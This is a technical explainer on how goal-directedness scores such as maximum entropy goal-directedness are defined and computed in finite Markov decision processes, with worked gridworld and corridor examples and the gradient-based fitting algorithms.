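# Computing goal-directedness scores in finite Markov decision processes: algorithms and cost

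## What is a goal-directedness score, and what must be computed to get one?

A goal-directedness score measures how well the behaviour of a system, such as an animal, a chess program or a neural network, fits the hypothesis that the system pursues a goal. Researchers have proposed several scores, partly because philosophers have long defined agents by their pursuit of goals, and partly because many of the harms people fear from advanced artificial intelligence would come from systems that pursue goals. Researchers compute the scores exactly in small artificial worlds with finitely many states and actions, where a computer can work out precisely what a competent agent with a given goal would do.

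### A mouse on a grid

A mouse starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid, with a piece of cheese in the top right. At each step it moves up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. This world is a Markov decision process (MDP). The nine squares are its states and the four moves are its actions. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to another. Here they are all 0 or 1, but on a windy grid, where the mouse could sometimes land a square too far, some would fall in between. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

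A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Pick any of the four moves with equal chance" is a policy, and so is "go right until you hit the wall, then go up". If we count only the policies that name one definite action for every square, there are 4⁹ of them, or 262,144. A utility function assigns a number to each state or transition, and the numbers add up over time; it stands for a hypothesised goal. For the cheese, let it be 1 for every move that ends on the cheese square and 0 for every other move. The horizon is the number of decisions in one episode, and four is just enough for the mouse to reach the cheese. (Some papers set no fixed end and shrink later utility by a constant discount factor instead.)

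Value iteration finds the best policy for a given utility function by working backwards from the end of the episode:

Vₙ(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [u(s, a, s′) + Vₙ₋₁(s′)]

Here Vₙ(s) is the value of state s with n decisions left, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, u is the utility of the move, and V₀ is 0 everywhere. With one decision left, the cheese square and its two neighbours are worth 1, since a single move from any of them can end on the cheese, and the other squares are worth 0. With two decisions left, the centre square is worth 1 as well. After two more rounds, the value reaches the start corner. The actions that achieved each maximum make up an optimal policy. The calculation evaluates 4 actions in each of 9 squares over 4 rounds, for a total of 144 evaluations.

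Real behaviour is seldom optimal, so a score also needs a model of imperfect choice, and the literature uses two. Suppose the mouse is in the top middle square with three decisions left. Moving right is worth 3, bumping into the top wall is worth 2 because it wastes a step, and moving left or down is worth 1. An ε-greedy policy takes an optimal action except with a small probability ε, when it picks one of the others at random, however bad they are. At ε = 0.3 the mouse moves right with probability 0.7 and makes each of the three mistakes with probability 0.1. A soft-optimal policy gives better actions exponentially higher probability, so worse mistakes are less likely. A rationality parameter β controls how strongly it favours better actions, from uniform random choice at β = 0 to optimal choice at infinity. Applied directly to these four values, β = 1 gives probabilities of about 0.61 for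 moving right, 0.22 for the bump and 0.08 each for moving left and down. The full method first recomputes the values by soft value iteration, which replaces the maximum with a log-sum-exp.

### Goals as a way to predict

The idea behind all the scores comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considered how a person might predict the moves of a good chess computer. The person can work out the best move, given the aims of chess, and expect the computer to make it. Tracing the computer's circuits is hopeless, and its program has become too complex even for the people who wrote it. We predict a mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another in the same way. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) later spelled out the procedure: treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation, work out what it ought to want,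 and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as the evidence requires. Dennett calls any system a true believer if this procedure reliably predicts much of its behavior.

An MDP makes most of this easy to formalise. The mouse sees which state it is in and the transition probabilities are fixed, so beliefs need no separate treatment. The utility function represents what the mouse wants, and β or ε accounts for the downward revision from perfect rationality. What remains is to attribute a goal *to the extent* that doing so predicts behaviour. Dennett applied the procedure to thermostats, and he mentions an electrician who protected a water pump by reasoning that lightning always wants the best way to ground. If even lightning qualifies, successful prediction alone is a weak test, so the goal has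 to predict behaviour better than some description without one.

### Four kinds of score

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as a gain in predictive accuracy. MEG is the expected log-probability that the best-fitting soft-optimal policy assigns to the system's actions, minus the same quantity for uniform random choice. It is measured in nats (natural-log units) and ranges from 0 for random behaviour to a maximum of the horizon times the log of the number of actions.

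In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compute the posterior probability, given a recorded trajectory, that a system is an agent, which optimises a utility function, rather than a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs. The two descriptions have equal prior probability, so a posterior above one half favours the agent.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) uses a ratio of sampling probabilities. One such ratio divides the probability of getting a policy by drawing a random utility function and solving for a near-optimal policy by the probability of getting the same policy when drawing at random without regard to any utility function. A ratio of 1 is neutral, and a high ratio means that the policy does well on an unusually large share of the utility functions one might draw.

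*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023* (Kosoy, 2023) proposes scoring goal-directedness as the difference between two description lengths. The first is the length of the shortest program for any policy that serves a given goal at least as well as the observed policy. The second, which is subtracted from the first, is the length of the shortest description of the goal together with a prior over environments. The score is high when the goal and prior can be described briefly but any policy that serves the goal at least as well as the observed one requires a long program.

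These four quantities are related. Suppose the mouse takes one of the shortest routes to the cheese. There are 4⁴ = 256 possible sequences of four moves, so choosing moves uniformly at random gives its route a probability of 1/256. The best-fitting soft-optimal policy for the cheese goal has infinite β and gives each of the six shortest routes a probability of 1/6. The mouse's MEG is the log of the ratio of these probabilities, ln(256/6), or about 3.75 nats. The maximum possible score is 4 × ln 4, or about 5.55 nats. The mouse scores lower because the cheese goal doesn't determine which of the six routes to take.

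Putting the same two probabilities into Bayes' rule at even prior odds gives the goal hypothesis a posterior probability of (1/6) ÷ (1/6 + 1/256), or 0.98. Orseau and colleagues use richer models of both agents and devices, so their figure would differ. At even prior odds, the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio, and MEG is the expected log of such a ratio. MacDermott and colleagues read MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Xu and Rivera's ratio compares the probabilities of whole policies, while the other two compare the probabilities of actions. The description-length gap is also the log of a ratio, because a simplicity prior typically gives a program of k bits a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, which makes a difference in length the log of a ratio of weights.

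In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse chooses once between left and right and heads for the cheese with probability 0.8. The best soft-optimal prediction of its choice has an expected log-probability of −0.50, and a uniform guess has −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69 nats.

### Planner, search and baseline

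Three computations recur in goal-directedness scores. A planner predicts the behaviour that a candidate goal would produce. When the right goal is unknown, the algorithm searches or averages over the candidates. A baseline predicts the behaviour without reference to any goal.

| Score | Planner | Treatment of goals | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEG (MacDermott and colleagues) | Soft value iteration | Best member of a utility family | Uniform random choice |
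| Posterior probability (Orseau and colleagues) | Ordinary planning, then ε-greedy choice | Weighted average over a list of goals | Weighted average over devices |
| Sampling ratio (Xu and Rivera) | Ordinary planning for randomly drawn goals | Classifier trained on the resulting policies | Policies drawn at random |
| Description-length gap (Kosoy) | None; a search for the shortest policy that does as well | Best of all computable utility functions | The length of that policy's program |

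MEG follows the pattern most closely. If researchers already have a particular goal in mind, they don't need to search over goals and only have to fit β.

The posterior probability differs from MEG in its baseline. MEG uses uniform random choice, which almost any regular behaviour beats, whereas the posterior probability uses a device, which can itself behave regularly. If the mouse runs in circles, MEG will be high when the utility family includes a function that rewards circling. But a rule such as "at a wall, turn left" predicts the circles just as well, so with a device as the baseline they are no longer evidence of a goal. However, this baseline must also be fitted.

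To compute the sampling ratio, the researcher first solves the MDP for thousands of random utility functions, mixes the resulting policies with random ones, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. Scoring a new policy then requires no further planning, but it doesn't identify which goal the policy serves. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.9 that the policy came from the goal-based half, the score is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

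Unlike the other measures, Kosoy's has no step that predicts actions. It also uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. No algorithm can compute this length in general, so the measure as currently defined gives no procedure for computing a score.

Any deterministic policy is optimal for the utility function that assigns 1 to exactly the actions the policy takes and 0 to everything else. If the search may pick that function, every such policy gets the maximum score and the score is worthless, so all four methods have to guard against this. MacDermott and colleagues let utility depend only on chosen variables, for example on states and not on actions. Orseau and colleagues allow just four goals in their experiments, one for each coloured balloon on their grid. Xu and Rivera count how often a policy is optimal across many randomly drawn utility functions,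 so one contrived function hardly matters, and they can also favour functions that are zero almost everywhere. Kosoy penalizes a goal by the length of its description. A utility function that merely copies the policy takes about as many bits to describe as the policy does, so the difference between the two lengths is roughly zero.

So every score depends on a restriction that a researcher chose. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective quantity and that a score reflects only how well a formal model fits the system. In one of their examples, a grid contains no cheese, so every policy is equally good at getting cheese and a random walk looks the same as a search for it. MEG is 0 here, as it is for any utility function that the system cannot affect. They reply that 0 is also the highest score possible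 in this case, so all behaviours tie.

The tie seems harmless if the score is read as evidence, since a goal that predicts nothing gets no credit. Their wider point is harder to dismiss, but Dennett had accepted much of it in 1971, when he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. In practice, a score is hard to interpret without knowing which goals and which baseline were used to compute it.

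### What goes in, and how the task differs from finding the goal

Computing a score requires the behaviour, given as a policy or as recorded trajectories, and some access to the environment. MEG can be computed from either form of behaviour, because an average over trajectories approximates the expectation under the policy and approaches the true value as recordings accumulate. Orseau and colleagues score single trajectories, some as short as 25 steps. The sampling ratio and the description-length gap apply to the whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never came up.

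Access to the environment means either a transition model for planning or a simulator for trying out policies. MacDermott and colleagues point out that recordings alone are not enough for MEG, because the algorithm has to compare the system with policies that nobody has run. Kosoy's measure is again the exception, and takes no transition model because the things it fits include a prior over environments.

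Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a utility function from behaviour, can use much the same inputs, and MEG and the posterior probability both adapt IRL algorithms. But IRL is used to find out *which* goal a system has, whereas a goal-directedness score measures how well *any* goal fits. An IRL algorithm run on a mouse that moves at random will still return a utility function, but the score will show that even this best candidate predicts no better than guessing. If several utility functions explain the mouse's behaviour equally well, someone using IRL has to choose among them or report a tie, but the tie doesn't affect MEG because they all give the same number.

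A goal-directedness score also differs from a test of task performance. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the moves of a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, with those of an optimal policy for reaching a goal square in gridworlds. In one version, the grid contained a key but no door for it to open. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Those detours are errors when compared with the optimal policy, but a score that searches over goals could count them as signs of a second goal, provided that its utility family includes a function that puts some value on keys.

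## How is the score computed when the goal is known?

Suppose we want to know how strongly a mouse pursues cheese, and don't care what else it might be after. That settles the utility function. Known-utility MEG is the gain in predictive accuracy from assuming that the mouse pursues this one goal, at whatever level of competence fits it best. MacDermott and colleagues compute it from a set of candidate policies, one for every level of success that a pursuer of the goal could have. The best predictor in the set gives the score:

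MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ln π′(a | s) | π ] + h · ln m

Here π is the observed policy, π′ is a candidate policy, h is the horizon and m is the number of actions. The sum runs over the h decisions of an episode, and "| π" means that the observed policy chooses the actions and so determines which states are visited. The last term, h · ln m, comes from subtracting the baseline of uniform random choice, which gives every action a log-probability of −ln m at each of the h decisions.

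### One candidate for each level of success

A level of success is an expected total utility. The set includes every value that some policy attains, so an agent that pursues its goal imperfectly can still count as goal-directed. But many policies can have the same value. In the paper's running example, the cheese is equally likely to be on the mouse's left or right, and the mouse sees where the cheese is and makes one move. A mouse that heads for the cheese with probability 0.8 on either side succeeds 80% of the time. A mouse that always gets cheese on the right but gets cheese on the left only 60% of the time also succeeds 80% of the time. Wanting cheese doesn't explain the difference between the two sides, so a candidate meant to represent only the goal should leave that difference out.

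MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the policy with the highest entropy at each level of success. Entropy measures how unpredictable a policy's actions are, and is the expected value of −ln π(a | s), summed over the decisions. The even-handed mouse's policy has an entropy of 0.50 nats and the lopsided mouse's has 0.34, so the even-handed policy is the candidate. This choice follows the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most uncertain distribution that meets the known constraints, because any other would add an assumption. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a second justification, from game theory. If an adversary may pick the true distribution from all those that meet the constraints, the maximum entropy distribution minimizes the predictor's expected log loss.

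### Soft value iteration

To find the highest-entropy policy at a given expected utility, we can replace the constraint with a price (a Lagrange multiplier). Let each unit of utility count for β nats of entropy, and look for the policy that maximises

entropy + β · expected utility

Suppose the policy that maximizes the objective has expected utility u. Any other policy with expected utility u has the same second term in the objective, so its entropy can't be higher. The maximizing policy is therefore the maximum entropy policy for u.

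Sun (2021), in *Note on Maximum Entropy RL and Soft Value Iteration*, points out why ordinary value iteration can't solve this directly: the entropy term makes the reward for an action depend on how likely the policy is to take it. Working backwards still succeeds, because the best mixture of actions in a single state has a simple formula. Let Q(a) be the value of action a. We want probabilities ρ(a) that maximise Σ ρ(a) · [β · Q(a) − ln ρ(a)], and the answer is

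ρ(a) = exp(β · Q(a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(a′))

To check this, rewrite the quantity we are maximising as ln Σ exp(β · Q(a)) minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of ρ from this formula. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So the answer is unique, and the best achievable total is the log-sum-exp, which takes the place of the maximum in ordinary value iteration. With n decisions left:

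Qₙ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [u(s, a, s′) + Vₙ₋₁(s′)]

Vₙ(s) = (1/β) · ln Σₐ exp(β · Qₙ(s, a))

with V₀ = 0 everywhere. This is soft value iteration, and the policy that takes each action with probability proportional to exp(β · Qₙ(s, a)) is the soft-optimal policy.

As β rises from minus infinity to infinity, the expected utility of the soft-optimal policy rises continuously from the lowest attainable value to the highest. Some β therefore yields each expected utility in between, and the search over the whole candidate set reduces to a search for one number. MEG adapts the maximum causal entropy method of IRL, which Brian Ziebart developed. That method requires the model to match the demonstrator on several features at once, each with its own weight. MEG constrains only the expected utility, so β is the only weight to fit.

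In the mouse example, the utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The soft-optimal policy heads for the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The expected utility is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The mouse's score of 0.19 nats, out of a possible 0.69, comes from this policy.

The word "causal" in the method's name matters when the environment is random, because the entropy above measures only the unpredictability of the actions, not that of the environment. Gleave and Toyer warn against the shortcut of weighting each trajectory by its probability under the environment times the exponential of its utility, which treats the agent as if it could influence random outcomes. Suppose one action is worth 1 for certain, and another is worth 3 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.75. At β = 1, the soft-optimal policy takes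 the safe action with probability 0.56, while the shortcut gives 0.32.

### Algorithm 1, step by step

MacDermott and colleagues find β by gradient ascent. Their Algorithm 1 takes an MDP with its utility function and an observed policy, and proceeds as follows.

1. Choose a starting value for β and a learning rate α, which controls the size of the steps.
2. Run soft value iteration, from the last decision back to the first, to get Q for every state and action.
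3. Convert the Q-values into the soft-optimal policy.
4. Compute the gap g, which is the expected utility of the observed policy minus that of the soft-optimal policy.
5. Add α · g to β.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until β settles.
7. Return the expected log-probability that the final soft-optimal policy assigns to the observed actions, minus that of uniform random choice.

Step 4 requires a forward pass, which starts with the probabilities of the starting states, multiplies by the policy and the transition probabilities to get the distribution over states after each move, and sums the expected utility over the moves. The observed policy needs only one pass because its expected utility does not depend on β, whereas the soft-optimal policy needs a new pass for each β.

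The update raises β when the real mouse gets more cheese than the model mouse, because the model is then choosing too randomly, and lowers β when the real mouse gets less. Less obviously, this difference in utility is also the right direction for improving the log-probability, and following it leads to the best β rather than just a local peak. Both facts follow from a short identity.

### Why the search has a single peak

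Write Lₙ(s) for β · Vₙ(s), the log-sum-exp before the division by β. (A program does well to store this quantity anyway, because the division fails at β = 0, where the soft-optimal policy is simply uniform.) The recursion becomes

β · Qₙ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [β · u(s, a, s′) + Lₙ₋₁(s′)]

Lₙ(s) = ln Σₐ exp(β · Qₙ(s, a))

and the log-probability of an action is β · Qₙ(s, a) − Lₙ(s). On average over the next state, then, the log-probability of an action is β times the utility it earns, plus the L of the state it leads to, minus the L of the state it came from. Now add these up over an episode. Each state along the way contributes its L once with a plus and once with a minus, and the two cancel. Only the starting state is left, since L₀ is zero at the end. So

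predictive accuracy = β · E[U | π] − E[Lₕ(s₀)]

where U is the total utility of an episode and s₀ is the starting state. Gleave and Toyer derive this identity for IRL. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (2022) has the version for episodes with no fixed end, in which a discount factor shrinks later log-probabilities just as it shrinks later utilities.

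To get the gradient, differentiate with respect to β. The first term gives E[U | π]. For the second, the derivative of a log-sum-exp is the average of the derivatives of its terms, weighted by the soft-optimal probabilities. At the last decision, this average is the utility that the soft-optimal policy expects from that decision. Each step backwards adds the expected utility of one more decision, until the derivative at the starting state is the soft-optimal policy's expected total. The gradient is therefore

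E[U | π] − E[U | soft-optimal policy at β]

which is the gap g in step 4.

A second backward pass shows that the predictive accuracy is concave in β. At the last decision, β · Q₁(s, a) is linear in β, and the log-sum-exp of linear functions is convex. At each earlier decision, averaging over next states preserves convexity, and so does taking the log-sum-exp, so E[Lₕ(s₀)] is convex in β. The predictive accuracy is a linear function minus this convex function, so it is concave and any local maximum is global. Gradient ascent with a small enough step therefore approaches the global maximum.

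We can also find β by bisection. Because the accuracy is concave, the soft-optimal policy's expected utility never falls as β rises, so we can search for the β at which it equals the observed policy's. Bisection does this by repeatedly halving an interval containing the answer, and it needs no learning rate.

The identity also implies that the observed policy affects the score only through its expected utility. The even-handed mouse and the lopsided mouse both get the cheese 80% of the time, so both score 0.19, even though the lopsided one is easier to predict. For a single known goal in an MDP, MEG ranks all policies that do better than chance in the same order as expected utility does. It also allows comparison between tasks, because it measures the minimum number of nats by which a policy must depart from random behaviour to do that well. An easy goal requires little departure, which is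 why the scores that MacDermott and colleagues report for optimal policies in a gridworld called CliffWorld mostly fall as the goal region grows.

### A corridor with three cells

An agent starts in cell 1 of a three-cell corridor and makes two moves, each left or right. Moving left from cell 1 leaves it in place. The utility is 1 if the agent ends in cell 3 and 0 otherwise, so it must move right both times to succeed. The observed policy moves right with probability 0.9 in every cell, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

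Take the backward pass first. With one decision left in cell 2, moving right is worth 1 and moving left is worth 0, so L₁ is ln(e^β + 1). With one decision left in cell 1, the agent can no longer reach cell 3, both moves are worth 0, and L₁ is ln 2. At the start, moving right leads to cell 2 and moving left leads back to cell 1, which gives

L₂ = ln[(e^β + 1) + 2] = ln(e^β + 3)

The four terms inside the last logarithm correspond to the four possible sequences of moves. The successful one has weight e^β and each of the three failures has weight 1. (The soft-optimal policy weights whole sequences by the exponential of their utility in every deterministic world with a fixed start, so the shortcut that fails for gambles is safe here.)

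The soft-optimal policy thus succeeds with probability e^β / (e^β + 3). Setting this equal to 0.81 gives e^β = 12.79, so β is about 2.55. The identity gives a predictive accuracy of 2.55 × 0.81 − ln 15.79, or about −0.69. Uniform random choice has a predictive accuracy of −2 ln 2, or about −1.39. The score is the difference, about 0.69 nats out of a possible 1.39.

We can confirm the figure from the fitted policy, which goes right with probability 0.87 at the start and 0.93 in cell 2. If the agent wasted its first move and is still in cell 1, the fitted policy goes right with probability 0.5. Averaging the log-probabilities over what the observed agent does gives −0.69 again. A predictor that used the agent's true probability of 0.9 of going right on every move would score 0.74, so the goal accounts for most of what can be predicted. Most of the shortfall comes from cell 1 after a wasted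 first move, where the observed agent keeps moving right although it can no longer succeed.

Algorithm 1 starts from β = 0 with a learning rate of 1. The first gap is 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56, so β moves to 0.56. The next values are 1.00, 1.34 and 1.59. After ten steps β has reached only 2.26, but the score is already 0.685 because the curve is nearly flat around its peak. Bisection on the interval from 0 to 8 locates β to within 0.01 in ten halvings.

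The same calculation for other policies shows how the score behaves across the whole range:

| Probability of moving right | Expected utility | Best β | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −∞ | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −1.22 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 1.06 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.55 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 5.00 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1 | ∞ | 1.39 |

The score is far from linear in competence. An agent that moves right 70% of the time succeeds nearly twice as often as a random one but scores less than a tenth of the maximum. Near the top of the range, a 1% chance of error on each move lowers the score by 0.12 nats.

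### Scale invariance

Utilities have no natural unit, so a score should not depend on whether we count cheese in grams or ounces, and MEG does not. If we multiply every utility by 10, the best β becomes a tenth of what it was, and the soft-optimal policy and the score stay the same. Adding a constant to the total utility also leaves the score unchanged, because it changes every policy's total by the same amount.

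Fitting β keeps the score from changing when the utilities are doubled. MacDermott and colleagues contrast this with plugging a utility function into the soft-optimal formula at β = 1, as people often do with neural networks in IRL. With β = 1, a mouse that always heads for the cheese gets a predictive accuracy of −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with doubled ones, so it seems more goal-directed just because the units changed. For the mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time, doubling lowers the accuracy from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than guessing.

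The fitted β depends on the units of utility, so the β values of two systems can be meaningfully compared only if the systems share a utility function. Although the score is scale-invariant, gradient ascent can overshoot when the utilities are too large for the learning rate. If the goal in the corridor is worth 100 and the learning rate is still 1, β goes from 0 to 56, drops below zero over the next three steps, and then rises to 80, while the correct value is 0.0255. Rescaling the utilities or using bisection avoids the problem.

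### Bounds, and policies that are exactly optimal

The score is at least 0 because uniform random choice (β = 0) is one of the candidates and scores 0. It is at most h · ln m because no log-probability is greater than zero. A policy reaches this upper bound when it is the only optimal policy.

When the observed policy is optimal, β grows without bound, because no soft-optimal policy with a finite β attains the maximum expected utility and the gap g therefore stays positive. In the corridor, an agent that always moves right has a score of ln 4 − ln(1 + 3e^−β) at a given β. This is 0.02 nats below the limit of ln 4 at β = 5 and about 0.0001 below it at β = 10. Because g shrinks as β grows, β takes about a thousand steps to reach 8 with a learning rate of 1. Algorithm 1 approaches the limit but never reaches it, so an implementation can stop early with almost no loss of accuracy. It can also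 use ordinary value iteration to check whether the observed policy attains the maximum expected utility and, if so, compute the limit directly.

When several policies are optimal, the limit is the optimal policy with the highest entropy. MacDermott and colleagues describe it as an equal mixture of the best actions, which holds for a single decision. Over several decisions, however, the limit policy favours actions that keep more optimal routes open. For example, after the mouse on the three-by-three grid first moves right, one of the shortest routes to the cheese continues right and two go up, so the limit policy goes up with probability 2/3. This makes all six shortest routes equally likely, as the mouse's score of 3.75 nats requires.

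That mouse acts optimally but still scores well below the maximum. One critic objected to the authors that the upper bound depends on the optimal policy being unique, which it often isn't. One of the authors agreed that it often isn't but defended the result, arguing that following the unique optimal policy for a goal is strong evidence of pursuing it, whereas following one of many optimal policies is more likely to be an accident. In the extreme case of a constant utility function, every policy is optimal, and nobody would want to give them all the top score.

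This seems right if MEG measures evidence, but it means a low score can come from either a goal that is easy to achieve or a system that hardly pursues it. Dividing by the score of an optimal policy for the same goal would help distinguish the two cases.

The critic also doubted whether the property extends smoothly to policies that are nearly optimal. The author recalled, without a proof to hand, that the score rises with expected utility for any policy that does better than uniform random choice. The identity supplies the proof. For each fixed β, the predictive accuracy is a straight line in the policy's expected utility, with slope β. The score is the upper envelope of all these lines, so it is convex and continuous. It is zero at the expected utility of random choice and can only rise from there in either direction. (The same critic found that the original proof of the *lower* bound was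 wrong. The author agreed, and the argument from β = 0 replaced it.)

### Policies that minimise utility

A policy that reliably fails can also score highly. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese is as predictable as one that always runs towards it, so its best β is minus infinity and its score is also 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because the score is meant to capture how unlikely it is that a policy's performance on a utility function is accidental, and perfect avoidance is no more likely to be accidental than perfect pursuit. This seems useful for someone worried about harm, since a system that reliably minimises human welfare shouldn't get a score near zero.

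But an agent that avoids a state gets the maximum score only if there is just one way to avoid it. In the corridor, the agent that always moves left scores 0.29, while the agent that always moves right scores 1.39. Three of the four sequences miss cell 3, so missing it is weak evidence that the agent is trying to avoid it.

MacDermott and colleagues note that the score can be made signed by multiplying it by −1 when the policy does worse than random. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a different signed measure. It compares a model's performance on a task with what the model could achieve by making full use of its capabilities, so that 1 means full use, 0 means random performance and a negative value means worse than random. A weak model can therefore score 1. Known-utility MEG doesn't adjust for capability, so a system that lacks the ability to reach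 a goal scores low even if it makes full use of the capabilities it has.

### Goals that the system can't affect

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is 0 for any utility function that no decision influences, as in the grid without cheese. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so the gap g is zero for every β and no candidate beats uniform random choice. Rajcic and Søgaard examine how far this result extends with two variants of the mouse example. In one, a stone that can't move replaces the mouse. In the other, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They think the proof may cover the stone, but they are less sure about the black hole, because the mouse still makes choices that lead through different states.

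However we settle that, the computation depends only on whether the choices change the expected utility. If the utility function assigns the same value to both routes into the black hole, the score is 0. If it assigns a higher value to, say, the longer route, the mouse can affect the expected utility and may score above 0. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the answer depends on how we formalise the situation, but when the utility function is known, the researcher has already made that choice.

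### Working from recordings

When researchers have only recorded trajectories of a system's behavior, they average over those trajectories to estimate the expectation under the policy. MacDermott and colleagues call the result an unbiased and consistent estimate of the score.

The estimate is consistent, but it is unbiased only for a β chosen in advance. Algorithm 1 picks the β that best fits the recordings, including their chance variation, so the estimate is too high on average. The bias is large for tiny samples. A single recorded choice in the mouse example always gives 0.69, the maximum, even if the mouse chose at random. With two recordings of the mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the choices agree with probability 0.68, which gives 0.69, and otherwise the estimate is 0. The average is therefore 0.47, while the true score is 0.19. By standard likelihood theory, the excess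 shrinks to roughly 1/(2N) nats for N independent recordings, or 0.005 for a hundred.

The cancellation behind the identity relies on the recorded transitions following the true transition probabilities. Gleave and Toyer caution that in a random environment, a finite sample might not follow them. Suppose the agent with the gamble from earlier takes it once and wins 3, although no policy has an expected utility above 1. If we put the recorded utility into step 4, the gap is positive at every β, so β grows without limit, and the identity eventually returns a predictive accuracy above zero, which is impossible for a log-probability.

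Averaging the log-probabilities of the recorded actions directly is safer, because chance then affects only which states appear in the sample. This average may not be concave in β, but β is the only parameter to fit, so it is enough to try a range of values and keep the one that gives the highest average.

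## How is the score computed when the goal is unknown?

A researcher may suspect that a system is pursuing something without knowing what. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that might be trying to influence its users' preferences, though nobody can say in which direction. The researcher then picks a utility family, meaning a set of candidate utility functions, and looks for the member that predicts the behaviour best. Unknown-utility MEG is the score of that member:

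MEG(π) = max over u in the family of MEG(π, u)

Here MEG(π, u) is the known-utility score for the goal u, computed with the best β for u. Enlarging the family cannot lower the score, because every old candidate is still available. Any single candidate gives a lower bound, so a search that misses the best one understates the score.

Searching over a very small family of utility functions adds nothing to the score. If utility may depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are three candidates up to scaling and shifting: the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or doesn't care. The first two give the same score because β can be negative, and the third gives zero. The mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time therefore still scores 0.19 nats.

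### The corridor with an unknown goal

The three-cell corridor shows the effect of a richer family of utility functions. The agent that goes right with probability 0.9 on each of its two moves scored 0.69 nats for the goal of ending in cell 3. Now let utility be any function of the cell the agent lands in. Adding a constant to every cell's utility doesn't change the score, so we can set cell 1's utility to zero. Let w₂ and w₃ be β times the utilities of cells 2 and 3.

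The soft-optimal policy weights each sequence of moves by the exponential of its total. Right-right lands in cells 2 and 3 and has weight e^(w₂ + w₃). Right-left and left-right each land once in cell 2 and once in cell 1, so both have weight e^w₂. Left-left has weight 1. The observed agent produces these sequences with probabilities 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, a ratio of 81 : 9 : 9 : 1. Setting w₂ and w₃ both to ln 9, or about 2.20, reproduces this ratio exactly. The score rises to 0.74, the most that any predictor could get.

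The best-fitting goal gives cells 2 and 3 the same utility, so the agent looks as if it were only getting away from cell 1. This explains why it tends to move right even after a wasted first move, which the earlier goal of reaching cell 3 couldn't explain.

The change is larger for an agent that always moves left. Its score rises from 0.29 when the goal is to avoid cell 3 to the maximum of 1.39 when the goal is to seek cell 1, because only one sequence stays in cell 1 throughout.

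### Maximum causal entropy IRL

MEG adapts maximum causal entropy IRL and takes its search for the best utility function from that method almost unchanged. The IRL method starts from a list of features of behaviour, such as the number of visits to each cell. It then finds the policy with the highest entropy among those whose average features equal the demonstrator's. Each of these equality constraints has a Lagrange multiplier, and the multipliers are the weights of a utility function that is linear in the features. In the corridor, the features are visits to cells 2 and 3, and the weights are w₂ and w₃.

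The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights, runs soft value iteration, and counts the features of the resulting policy. It then raises the weight of every feature that occurs more often for the agent than for the model, lowers the others, and repeats. With zero weights in the corridor, the model moves at random and averages 0.75 visits to cell 2 and 0.25 to cell 3, while the agent averages 0.99 and 0.81. With a learning rate of 1, the first step adds these differences to the weights, which become 0.24 and 0.56.

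Gleave and Toyer show that for linear utilities this loop also maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. The likelihood interpretation also applies to non-linear utilities such as neural networks, but the original justification doesn't, because there is no longer a fixed list of features to match. They remark that the method still seems to work well in practice.

MEG restores a justification by requiring it to hold only for each utility function separately. For any single utility function, linear or not, the soft-optimal policies are the most random policies that reach each level of expected utility. Each utility function in the family therefore has a properly derived set of predictions, and the search only compares these functions.

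### Algorithm 2 and its gradient

Let θ stand for the parameters that pick out a member of the family, such as the weights of a neural network. Algorithm 2 of MacDermott and colleagues keeps the loop of their known-utility algorithm, including the update of β. In each round, it also computes the gradient of the accuracy with respect to θ and moves θ by the learning rate times this gradient. The loop ends when a stopping rule applies.

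The new gradient follows from the identity behind the known-utility score,

predictive accuracy = β · E[U_θ | π] − E[Lₕ(s₀)]

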